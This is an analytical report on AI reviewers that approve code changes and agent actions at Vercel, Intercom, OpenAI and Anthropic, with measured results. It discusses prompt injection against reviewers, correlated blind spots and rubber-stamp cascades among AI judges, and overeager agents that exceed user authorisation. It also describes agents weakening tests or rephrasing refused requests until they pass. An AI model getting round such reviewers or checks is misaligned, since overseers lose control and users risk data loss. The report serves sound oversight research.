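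The two groups probably also contain different kinds of work. When agents write nearly everything, the few changes people still write are likely to include emergencies and jobs too awkward to hand over. Their revert rate of 5.39% is three times the usual rate in Vercel's repository, which suggests they are unusual. A better test of the reviewer would take AI-written changes of 20 lines or fewer and compare those it approved with those that people approved.

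In the first four weeks of wider use, Intercom shipped 497 changes that Claude wrote and the AI reviewer approved. These changes are a suitable group to study, but the company doesn't give a separate revert rate for them.

Intercom also reports that downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35% while the number of releases doubled. That's encouraging for its use of AI in general, but downtime fell over 11 months, and Intercom had used AI approval for only a few weeks when it reported the result.

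Intercom also argues that people had approved every product change that caused a past outage. This was bound to be true if people approved nearly all changes, so it can't show that an AI reviewer would have done better. North extends the claim to every past outage, although Intercom says that most of its largest outages didn't come from changes to product code.

### What the human reviews were worth

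Vercel measured the human reviews it was giving up. Before the trial, 52% of approvals had no comment, and 18% took less than five minutes. Phamous and colleagues call the quick approvals rubber stamps and describe compulsory review as "theater".

The figures don't quite prove that, because someone who carefully reads a correct change may have nothing to say about it, and five minutes is enough to check a new shade of grey. The rate at which reviewers send changes back is more informative, and Vercel reports that it was 0.9% for low-risk pull requests. Reviewers would therefore have sent back between 6 and 14 of the 671 changes that skipped review, depending on whether the 0.9% is a share of all low-risk changes or only of the reviewed ones. Engineers reverted none of the 671, so whatever reviewers would have objected to was probably minor, or the changes' authors fixed it later. That seems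 a small loss for the time saved, and it supports Vercel's policy better than the count of silent approvals does.

One rollback during the trial followed an incident caused by a change to how the site redirects visitors. The classifier had labelled the change high risk, and a person then reviewed, approved and merged it. Phamous and colleagues say that the classifier caught the dangerous change and the human let it through. The reviewer did miss the fault, but the classifier hadn't found it either. It had only identified a risky kind of change, and Vercel's safeguard for high-risk changes is the same human review that failed.

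The company hoped that reviewers with fewer changes to read would read them better. Their load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over 5, and large high-risk changes got a first review in 9 hours, down from 24.7. Reviewers raised security concerns on 27.2% of high-risk changes, up from 6.3%, though some of that increase may have come from the system's comments warning them that a change was risky. Despite the lighter load, people still rubber-stamped 11.9% of high-risk changes, compared with 12.4% before.

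Assembled's *Code review bottlenecks* gives a more optimistic example from another maker of support software. The company merged 3.5 times as many large changes as it did before adopting coding agents, although its AI reviewer generally left large changes to people. The coding agents probably account for much of the increase.

These companies also test their AI reviewers against human judgement. Scanlan said that Intercom considered its system ready once its percentage agreement with human graders reached the high 90s. North reports that when people also reviewed changes that Rewind's bot had approved, they agreed with it about 99% of the time. High agreement is easy to achieve on changes that people almost always accept. If reviewers send back only 0.9% of low-risk changes, as at Vercel, a program that approved them all unread would agree with people about 99% of the time. A harder test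 would use changes with known faults and count how many the reviewer catches.

Intercom is building such a test from old pull requests, including ones with confirmed problems. In the webinar, Fin engineer Kesha Mykhailov said the company had already used it to find that a newer Claude model made the safety sub-agent worse, and so did not use the model there. But most comparisons between prompts had been inconclusive, because there were still too few examples to separate a real effect from the models' random variation. Intercom could detect a marked decline in its reviewer but might miss a slight one.

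### Why the merges got faster

The time savings are easier to believe than the safety results. Vercel's mean merge time fell from 29 hours to 10.9 hours. A few very slow pull requests raise the mean, so it overstates the typical wait. During the trial, the median was 2.3 hours for reviewed changes and half an hour for those that skipped review.

Fin's AI-approved changes merged in a median of 14.6 minutes, compared with 75.8 minutes for the whole organisation. At Customer.io, the median was 3.5 hours for all changes before the system was introduced and 33 minutes for the changes it approved. Both comparisons overstate the effect because they compare easy changes with a mix of easy and hard ones. Stark, at the software company Ona, offers better evidence. The median wait for a first approval there fell abruptly from 2 hours 49 minutes to under 5 minutes when a bot began approving low-risk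 changes in March 2026, and that timing makes the fall hard to attribute to anything else.

At Vercel, the busiest period for merging also moved from mid-afternoon to between 6 and 10 p.m. Pacific time, and the share of merges made at weekends rose by 6.3 percentage points. Engineers no longer have to wait for a colleague to come online, but fewer colleagues may be around at those times to help if a change goes wrong.

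### Limiting what a deceived model can do

An author can try to get a bad change past Vercel's classifier with prompt injection. Vercel filters out invisible characters, which can hide instructions, and tests the classifier against three kinds of injection before each release. But Phamous and colleagues don't rely on the model to resist injection, and cite research in which attackers got past 12 published defences between 71% and 100% of the time.

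Their main protection is to give the model very little power. It has no tools, so it can't run code, open files or contact other services. Ordinary software accepts only two labels from it, and turns one into an approval and the other into a warning comment. If the model fails or returns anything else, the pull request goes to a person as before. Vercel calls this "fail-open", though security engineers would normally call it failing closed, because the change stays blocked. The system also never automatically approves changes from untrusted authors, such as first-time contributors.

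With this design, an attacker who fully controls the model's output still can't use it to steal a password or delete a file. But the attacker can get an approval, which may be all they wanted. Limiting the model to two outputs doesn't prevent an attacker from making it label a dangerous change low-risk. Phamous and colleagues understate the worst case when they describe it as the automatic approval of one low-risk pull request.

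The ownership list, the limit on the number of files and the restriction on authors protect against a false approval because the model can't influence them. The ownership list is probably the most important, since it can require a person to approve changes to the login and payment code, however convincing the pull request is. Its value depends on how completely the company fills it in.

Rewind divides the work in a similar way. Its models report findings, and a small conventional program decides whether those findings justify approval. Separate rules always send changes involving secrets, encryption or the approval process itself to a person. Intercom gives its reviewer more to work with, including read access to the whole codebase, which it needs to trace a change's effects. Fin's *Webinar Q&A* explains that the reviewer runs in isolated, short-lived containers and that each repository has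 its own rules about which code it may approve. Any engineer can propose a change to the reviewer's prompts, but a colleague has to approve it.

### After the first results

None of the three companies appears to have published a new count of reverts or incidents since these reports. Vercel said in April that it had made the system permanent in its largest repository and was extending it to others. Customer.io's *Smarter together* repeats the figure of a sixfold gain in speed. A later interview, Honeycomb's *Fin's CTO on Building Great Engineering Organizations in the AI Era*, describes the share of Fin's changes that skip human review only as "meaningful", so it isn't clear whether the company ever reached 50%.

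Vercel and Fin have both had serious security or engineering failures, though neither company's AI reviewer seems to have caused them. In April 2026, hackers entered Vercel's internal systems and exposed credentials. OECD's *Vercel Breach via Compromised AI Tool Exposes Crypto Projects to Security Risks* (2026) traces the break-in to Context AI, a third-party tool. The breach still matters for the classifier's design, because a rule that trusts known authors fails if an attacker can log in as one of them.

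Fin's failure began when a coding agent mistakenly pushed hundreds of thousands of changes to the company's main repository. The changes slowed the automated tests and then made the repository unusable until GitHub's staff repaired it. A reviewer that decides whether a pull request may merge can't stop an agent from using its other permissions to do damage.

Vercel is more cautious with its AI SDK, an open-source toolkit for building AI applications. Vercel's *Building a software factory for AI SDK* calls human accountability the "core of trust" in agents' work. MacManus (2026) explains in *PRs NOT Welcome* that separate agents reproduce a reported bug, write a fix and review it, and a person then decides whether to merge it. Within four weeks, the agents were writing 25% to 35% of the project's merged changes.

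## Agents that write, review and merge: OpenAI's internal product and open-source projects

One team at OpenAI lets agents decide whether a change merges, a decision a person still makes on Vercel's AI SDK. In five months from late August 2025, the team built an internal software product of about a million lines without anyone writing code by hand. Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote the product, its tests, its CI/CD configuration and the first version of the file that instructs the agents.

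### How the OpenAI team works

Lopopolo (2026), a member of the team, describes its method in *Harness engineering*. An engineer gives Codex a task in a prompt, and Codex writes the change and reviews it. Codex then requests more specific reviews from other agents, revises the change until none of them requests further changes, and often merges it. People may review a pull request but don't have to, and agents now do almost all the reviewing. This is the fourth level of authority, and the agent that wrote the change takes part in the decision to merge it.

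By February 2026 the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. It grew from three engineers to seven and averaged 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken about ten times as long, but no one built a hand-written version for comparison.

The team stopped requiring human review because people's attention had become its scarcest resource. Agents produced changes far faster than engineers could check them. Lopopolo argues that in those conditions "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", but that the same policy would be irresponsible in a team that produced changes slowly. The policy also depends on the product having only hundreds of internal users and some outside testers, which makes faults easier to correct. If a fault exposes customers' data, a quick correction doesn't undo the exposure.

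The team relies on automatic checks instead of human reviewers. Each part of the product has a fixed sequence of layers, from data types to the user interface, and the checks reject code that connects the layers in any other order. Linters, programs that scan code for rule violations, enforce this structure along with file size limits and naming rules. Their error messages include instructions for fixing the violation. Codex can also start a separate copy of the product for each change, operate it through a browser and read its logs. After fixing a bug, it can provide one video of the failure and another of the repaired version. However, the team lets few of these checks block a merge, and when a test fails only some of the time, the team often reruns it and lets work continue.

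Lopopolo reports that progress was slow at first because the agents lacked tools and clear instructions. The team also found that one long instruction file left too little room for the task itself and soon went out of date, so they replaced it with a short guide to a larger set of documents.

Drift was the problem most relevant to review. Codex copies patterns already in the code, including bad ones, and reviews of individual changes evidently didn't stop the bad ones from spreading. For a time, engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". The team then wrote its preferences down as rules, and agents now regularly search for violations and propose fixes. Most of these fixes can be reviewed in less than a minute and are merged automatically. Lopopolo doesn't yet know whether the product's structure will stay coherent over years, and gives no revert rate or incident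 count, so people outside OpenAI can't tell how many faults the agent reviewers let through.

### Who reviews agents' code in open source

Public repositories provide far more data. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) counted reviews on 33,596 agent-written pull requests in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity. Of these, 20,621 (61%) had no recorded review. Agents alone reviewed 7,625 of the other 12,975, people alone reviewed 1,316, and both reviewed 4,034. People therefore left a recorded review on only 16% of all the pull requests.

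Someone may have read a pull request even if there is no record of a review. A maintainer can read a change and merge it without commenting, or discuss it in a chat that GitHub doesn't record. The developer who ran the agent may also have read the code before opening the pull request. Duma and colleagues count any pull request without comments as unreviewed, but at Vercel, 52% of human approvals came without a comment. Their total also includes pull requests that were never merged, where a lack of review did no harm.

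The 61% also depends heavily on the choice of projects. In repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, Duma and colleagues found no recorded review on 29% of the agents' pull requests and 35% of the people's. By subtraction, 74% of agents' pull requests in the remaining repositories had no recorded review. In the shared repositories, people took part in reviewing about 30% of all pull requests in each group, reviewed or not, but their comments differed. On agents' pull requests, 26% of human comments were instructions to an agent, such as an order to fix a failing test, compared with 2% on people's.

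In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) sampled 3,000 repositories that had pull requests from both agents and people, and traced the histories of the 2,860 they could still find. In May 2025, 34% of the repositories with agent-written pull requests merged all of them without human review; by February 2026, 13% did. Over roughly the same period, the share of all merged agent-written changes that had no human review fell from over 50% to about 12%, close to the 14% for human-written changes. Projects appear to have become more careful with agents' code as they received more of it.

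It's less clear that the added reviews were independent. Averaged across projects, 25% of merged agent-written pull requests involved a person other than the one who opened them, compared with 48% of human-written ones. In another 40%, the only person involved was the author on record, usually the developer who had run the agent. The share of agent-written changes with an independent human check is 66% if that developer counts as a second party, higher than for human-written changes, but only 25% if the developer counts as the author. Agarwal and colleagues consider both readings defensible. GitHub's rule for Copilot's coding agent supports the stricter reading, since the person who requested a change can't supply its required approval.

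The same ambiguity may explain an odd result in *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026), which separated pull requests by the kind of account that opened them. When people opened pull requests containing an agent's work, 79% of the merged ones had no comment or review from anyone else. When agents opened pull requests under their own accounts, only 1.3% closed without a human comment or review. A developer who checks their agent's work counts as an outside reviewer if the agent's account opened the pull request, but not if their own account did. People may also have been more suspicious of pull requests from an agent's account.

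Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) report in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* that 127 of the 281 pull requests reviewed only by agents were merged (45%), compared with 804 of the 1,176 reviewed only by people (68%). They conclude that agents should assist human reviewers, not replace them. This may be good advice, but the comparison only weakly supports it. Maintainers probably comment on the changes that interest them, so a change that only agents review may already be unlikely to merge. Some of the "agents" were security scanners, whose comments may indicate a problem with the code. A good reviewer also lowers the merge rate by stopping bad changes.

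The agents in that comparison commented but never approved anything. The figures therefore cover reviewers at the first level of authority and don't measure how well OpenAI's arrangement works.

### How a second approval can add little

*The End of Code Review*, a 2026 paper, argues for replacing human inspection with several independent agents that must all agree before a change goes ahead. It concedes that agents from the same model family may have the same blind spots. A worked example shows how much the approach depends on the agents being independent.

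Suppose a project's changes contain 100 faults, and reviewers A and B each miss 20 of them. If their misses are unrelated, B misses a fifth of the 20 that A missed, so 4 faults get past both. If B instead misses 60% of the faults A missed, 12 get past both, even though B still misses only 20 overall. The record shows two approvals in both cases, but three times as many faults get through in the second.

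Shared blind spots could produce that 60%, and so could misplaced trust. Suppose B's mistakes are unrelated to A's, but B passes half of the changes that A approved without examining them. Of the 20 faults A missed, 10 go through unexamined and B misses 2 of the other 10, so 12 pass again. This is a rubber-stamp cascade, and a longer chain makes it worse. If a third reviewer, C, misses 80% of what passed A and B, nearly 10 faults remain, whereas three independent reviewers would leave fewer than one. (Moderation has its own version, in which an appeal reviewer relies on the original decision.)

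The two causes need different remedies. Running B on another model may reduce shared blind spots, but it won't stop B from relying on A's verdict. Hiding A's verdict from B prevents that reliance but doesn't remove the blind spots. Lopopolo doesn't say whether OpenAI's agent reviewers use different models or can see one another's conclusions.

### Shared mistakes between models

Several studies have measured how often different language models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models from different companies. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes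 but have a larger proportion of them in common.

Kim and colleagues' 60% is how often two wrong models gave the same answer, while the 60% in the worked example is the chance that one reviewer misses a fault that the other has missed. Kohli (2026) comes closer to measuring that chance in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Kohli calculates that the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that the ten judges on another panel were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family or prompt style did not remove the shared errors.

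We can apply these results to the worked example. If two reviewers each miss a share p of faults, the share that both miss is p² + φp(1 − p), where φ is the correlation between their mistakes. This correlation is 0 when the mistakes are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide. The table uses p = 0.2.

| Basis for the correlation | φ | Faults that pass both reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated mistakes | 0 | 4% |
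| *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, range across groups of judges | 0.13 to 0.28 | 6% to 8% |
| Kohli, average pair | 0.39 | 10% |
| The worked example | 0.5 | 12% |
| Identical mistakes | 1 | 20% |

The example is therefore somewhat pessimistic for an average pair, although Kohli's most similar pair had a correlation of 0.6. Neither panel was reviewing pull requests, and Kohli's task probably exaggerates how much the models' mistakes overlap. It counted the majority view of 100 people as correct, and those people often disagreed, so some of the models' shared mistakes may be reasonable minority readings. Whether code crashes is usually less debatable. Even at Kohli's average correlation, a second reviewer catches about half of the faults the first one missed, though only about a third for the most similar pair.

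Shared mistakes also distort how models grade one another. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, and the judge accepted a wrong answer whenever it had made the same mistake. The judge therefore overrated weaker models, especially those from its own company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found a similar bias in nine judges, which all tended to give higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own. Excluding a model from judging its own work doesn't solve this, because a different model can be nearly as similar.

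For code, some of this favouritism may come from appearance. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) asked models to pick out their own solutions to short Python problems. Most chose the longer, better documented solution. One model, Claude Haiku, clearly preferred its own code in blind comparisons, but the preference disappeared when the researchers removed comments and standardised the names and formatting. A project could do the same before review, although comments can contain information a reviewer needs. Standardising the code wouldn't help catch a logic error that both the writing and reviewing models fail to recognise.

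### Fresh sessions and different models

An easy precaution is to start the review in a new conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models repair real software bugs and rate whether the repairs were correct. In a fresh conversation, a working repair got a higher rating than a failing one 99% of the time. When the model wrote and rated a repair in the same response, the figure fell to 89%, mostly because the model overrated failing repairs. Telling the model that it had written the code did not cause the bias by itself. Codex might overrate its own changes if it reviews them in the conversation where it wrote them.

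Using a different model as the reviewer can help too, but it's hard to tell whether the gain comes from the model being different or being better. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had written. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may have been the stronger reviewer. A cheaper model from another company did no better than Claude.

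Song's data are also incomplete, because Song excluded one set of reviews of uncertain origin and the remaining Claude reviews lack their original output. Even if the data are reliable, the best performer, the mixed pair, missed 43% of the planted errors. In an earlier pilot by Song, later reviewers who could see earlier conclusions only confirmed them. This is consistent with a cascade, but a small pilot by one researcher is weak evidence.

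In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 review each other's code on 116 programming problems. The reviewer read a draft and returned a final program without being able to run the code. When Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's drafts, the share of programs that worked rose from 71.6% to 89.7%. GPT-5.5's reviews of its own drafts raised it to 84.5%, so most of the gain didn't require a different model. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, the share fell from 91.4% to 82.8%, because GPT-5.5 fixed 3 programs and broke 13.

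A different reviewer can therefore do harm if it is weaker than the author and is allowed to rewrite the code. Claude working alone also beat the better mixed pair at about half the cost. Newer models have since replaced both, so the finding about relative ability will stay useful longer than the recommendation of a particular pair.

### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Agents can also let a fault through because each is responsible for only part of the work. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, after experiments in which people were less likely to help in an emergency when others were present. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model.

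One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The researchers chose goals that no program could meet at the same time, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A good result for one agent, or for a team on one task, therefore doesn't reliably predict how a team will behave on another task.

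Adding reviews did not reliably help. In some versions of the experiment, a reviewer had to approve each programmer's part before the programmer could finish it. The researchers tried separate reviewers, programmers who reviewed each other, and a manager who reviewed everything, then repeated all three with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task but was also unreliable. These results are relevant to OpenAI's method, which also repeats reviews until the agents approve, but the experiment measured how agents handled conflicting goals, not how many bugs they caught.

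Transcripts from the sepsis task suggest a reason. Agents in teams were less likely to run the complete program, to notice that it would miss sick patients, or to try to fix it if they did notice. Statistically, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the difference between single agents and teams. This explanation is plausible but not certain. Another model labelled the behaviours and had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels, though it had to support them with quotations. On the news task, the link between these behaviours and the results was weaker.

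The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements before dividing the work, and to name one programmer as safety lead, responsible for the finished system and free to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the single agent's level of safety. On the news task, it came close to that level for every model except Claude Opus 4.6, for which it closed only part of the gap. An independent ethics lead had a similar effect when agents wrote consulting proposals.

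The researchers tested only Claude models, so teams built on other models may behave differently. Still, the result gives a project some reason to make one reviewer responsible for the whole change before adding another to review one aspect of it.

### Whether automatic checks break the chain

Defenders of agent review can reply that reviewers don't make the final decision. Tests, type checks (which catch code that uses the wrong kind of data) and linters are deterministic, so they should give the same result every time for the same code, regardless of earlier approvals. They also run whether or not any agent treats the whole system as its responsibility, which would help with the failure that Srinivasan and colleagues found.

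Results from Xiang and colleagues show how much such a check can help. Claude wrote 116 programs, and GPT-5.5's reviews reduced the number that worked from 106 to 96. Using the problems' hidden tests to choose between each original draft and its reviewed version would have raised the number to 109, by keeping GPT-5.5's 3 repairs and rejecting its changes to the 13 programs it broke.

But neither model had written those tests. At OpenAI, Codex writes both the product and its tests, so one misunderstanding can affect both. If an agent wrongly believes that a discount applies after tax, it may write code that does this and a test that expects it. The test will then pass every time, which will make the mistake look more like correct behavior. In the worked example, tests that caught half of all faults, independently of the reviewers, would reduce the 12 faults that passed both reviewers to 6.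 If the tests shared the reviewers' blind spots and caught only a quarter of those 12, 9 would remain.

Automatic checks also can't determine what the product should do. In the sepsis task, no program both caught 95% of cases and met the cost limit, so a team that required both would never release anything. Someone has to decide which goal to relax before a test can enforce that decision.

The checks also need protection from the agents they are meant to restrain. An agent that can edit tests and pipeline configuration and merge its own changes can weaken a check unintentionally, for example by deleting a test that seems out of date. Rerunning failed tests can also hide real faults. If a fault makes a test fail half the time, the test will pass at least once in three runs 87.5% of the time, and the fault will look like an unreliable test.

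A project can close much of this gap with permissions. Rewind, for example, always sends changes in its approval process to a person for review. Open-source projects, however, often merge agents' changes to tests without human review. Among projects that merge some changes this way, Agarwal and colleagues found that 69% of agents' test changes had no human review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. People presumably skip the tests because they seem less risky than the product. But once agents review the product, the tests may be what most needs human review.

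## Codex Auto-review and Claude Code auto mode: models that approve an agent's actions

A coding agent can do harm before anyone reviews a pull request. It often runs commands on a developer's own computer, and the access that lets it run tests may also let it delete files, alter a live database or send private data to the wrong place. Coding products used to have the user approve risky commands one at a time. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can now use a second model instead. The product holds a proposed command until a separate model call approves or blocks it, which gives this reviewer write authority.

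*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) explains why OpenAI separates the reviewer from the working agent. Training pushes the working agent to finish the user's task, so it may treat a permission check as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether a particular action should run. However, both models usually come from the same company, so they may share blind spots, as agents that review each other's code can.

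### Approval fatigue

Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change, shell command and network connection. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, approval fatigue appeared within weeks, with people paying less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them. Users approved about 93% of prompts, and the figure was 97% by August 2026, when Anthropic published *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

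By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a permission prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. OpenAI also found that a sizable minority of its internal users let Codex run any command beginning with "python", which is close to letting it run anything.

Since most commands are harmless, a 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented and only 3% of permission prompts, which suggests that they can be critical when they stop to read. (A plan also gives them more to disagree with.)

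Experienced users seem to supervise differently. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Interrupting works well on an agent drifting off course, but it's little use against a command that deletes a database in under a second.

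### Codex's sandbox and the reviewer at its edge

Codex normally runs in a sandbox, where it can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands, but can't use the network. It has to request approval to go beyond these limits, for instance to download something or edit a file elsewhere. Before April 2026, users either answered these requests themselves or switched to a mode with no restrictions. Auto-review sends the requests to the reviewer.

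OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review* calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same. That's accurate, but in practice an agent that gets an answer overnight will do more than one that has to wait for its user until morning.

The reviewer is itself a Codex agent. It receives the user's messages, the working agent's visible messages, earlier commands and their results, and the exact action under review. It can look up missing facts, provided it changes nothing. It weighs the likely damage against what the user asked for. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that the reviewer can approve a low-risk action, or a high-risk one that the user has sufficiently authorised. OpenAI wants it to refuse actions such as sending secrets to an untrusted address, searching for passwords, weakening security settings or destroying data irreversibly.

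After a refusal, Codex gets the reviewer's reasons and an instruction not to pursue the same result another way. It has to find a safer method or stop and ask the user. Three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end the agent's turn. Without a limit, an agent could keep rephrasing a request until it passed. If a reviewer wrongly approved one dangerous request in ten, and its verdicts on repeated attempts were independent, an agent would have a 27% chance of getting at least one approval in three attempts and an 88% chance in twenty.

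Users can overrule a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action. The retry goes back to the reviewer, which can refuse again if company policy doesn't let users permit that kind of action.

### Reading a 99% approval rate

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the system with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user under the old arrangement. The reviewer approved 713 of them and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. Interruptions fell from 720 to 3, a factor of 240, which is close to OpenAI's general estimate of about 200.

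An approval rate of 99% (713 of 720 requests) doesn't show whether the reviewer is rubber-stamping, because a perfect reviewer would also have approved 713 if only 7 of the requests were dangerous. As with the high agreement rates at Intercom and Rewind, only a test on known bad cases can show whether the reviewer catches dangerous requests.

OpenAI ran such tests on artificial cases. The reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions, in which an agent trying to help goes beyond what the user authorised, and 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection. The 99.3% figure covers three kinds of harm, and it drops to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. Trębacz and colleagues say most of the additional misses weren't serious enough to refuse, and that researchers often agreed with the reviewer.

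If the reviewer catches 90.3% of dangerous requests, and all 7 of its refusals in the snapshot were correct, there were probably about 8 dangerous requests among the 720, and about one got through. That's reassuring as long as real dangerous requests resemble the artificial ones. If the reviewer caught only a tenth of the real ones, the same 7 refusals would imply about 70 dangerous requests, of which 63 got through.

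OpenAI also compared the reviewer's decisions with those of its users. The reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved, so it rarely blocks actions that users would allow. The comparison doesn't show whether the users or the reviewer were right about the remaining 0.9%.

### Auto mode's two-stage classifier

Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026. It can work without a sandbox, so its reviewer, which Anthropic calls the classifier, may be judging commands that run directly on the user's machine. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier doesn't review file reads, file searches or actions that match a user's narrow permission rules. It also skips edits to files inside the project, because people can inspect and undo them through version control. It reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files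 outside the project. Auto mode suspends users' broadest rules, such as permission to run any Python command, because they would let the most dangerous commands through unreviewed.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no to whether it should block the action, under instructions to block when in doubt. Most actions pass and run immediately. If the model answers yes, it rereads the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. This reasoning is slow and expensive, so the classifier uses it only for the few actions flagged in the first stage.

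After a refusal, Claude looks for a safer approach. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user to step in.

### Withholding the agent's arguments

Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's commands, but removes everything the agent wrote in its own words. An agent may wrongly conclude that the user implicitly agreed to deleting a branch, and a reviewer that reads the agent's argument may accept it. Anthropic also removes the results of earlier commands, because files and web pages can contain prompt injections.

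Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the command results made it worse at catching overeager actions. When given only the commands, it caught the most overeager actions but also blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

OpenAI withholds less from its reviewer. The reviewer doesn't receive the agent's hidden reasoning, but it does get the results of the agent's commands and the agent's visible messages, which can contain the same rationalisations. These inputs also give it facts that Anthropic's classifier lacks. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job 4127, the proof that the job belongs to the user may be in the result of an earlier search. Anthropic accepts the loss of this information in order to resist prompt injection.

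A similar problem arises when one agent delegates work to another. The first agent's instructions replace the user's messages, so whatever it asks for looks authorised, and the classifier could rely on permission that no person gave. Auto mode therefore reviews the task when the first agent delegates it, while the user's request is still available for comparison. It reviews the second agent's actions again when the work comes back, but then only adds a warning if it finds a problem.

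### The March results

Anthropic published three tests of the classifier at launch.

| Test | Cases | Error rate, first stage alone | Error rate, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions by Anthropic staff, wrongly blocked | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions, missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks, missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts the false rejection rate from about 8.5% to 0.4%, but also lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic had good reason to accept this trade, since a session with 200 actions would otherwise have about 17 false rejections. Even at the lower rate, such a session has a 55% chance of at least one, so it matters that a rejection only makes Claude look for another approach.

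Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number". It's the most relevant of the three figures because it comes from actions Claude really attempted, but it's also the least certain. The classifier missed 9 of 52 cases, and a sample that small is consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample includes only overeager actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterwards. It leaves out those that nobody noticed, which the classifier may also find harder to catch.

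In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, it might treat a user's request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic's engineers tried rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no fix that helped enough to justify the other errors it caused.

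Anthropic concluded that auto mode was much better for people who had turned off permission checks, but arguably worse for people who carefully approved every action. Its case for making auto mode the default therefore depended on how many users were careful.

### The study of 1,053 testers

To find out, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no damage.

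The testers blocked the dangerous command 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. The other two cells of this table can be calculated from those totals.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
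| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The right-hand column shows that these testers would have added little as a second check. They caught 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or 5%, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

The testers weren't working on their own code, so the 13.6% probably understates how careful people are when the stakes are real. Someone who approves the deletion of practice files loses nothing, and may reasonably assume that a study wouldn't let anything terrible happen. A developer connected to a company's real database has more reason to read the prompt. Still, this difference can't easily explain a gap as large as the one between 13.6% and 89%.

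The test may also have suited the classifier, whose job is to compare commands with what the user asked for. A command substituted into a session is likely to have little to do with the task. Real overeager actions are harder to spot because they look like a sensible next step. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier blocked harmless commands in the study, so the comparison covers only how often they allowed commands they should have blocked.

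Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this decline, but some of it could have another cause if the fastest testers, who were more likely to reach 50 prompts, were also the least careful.

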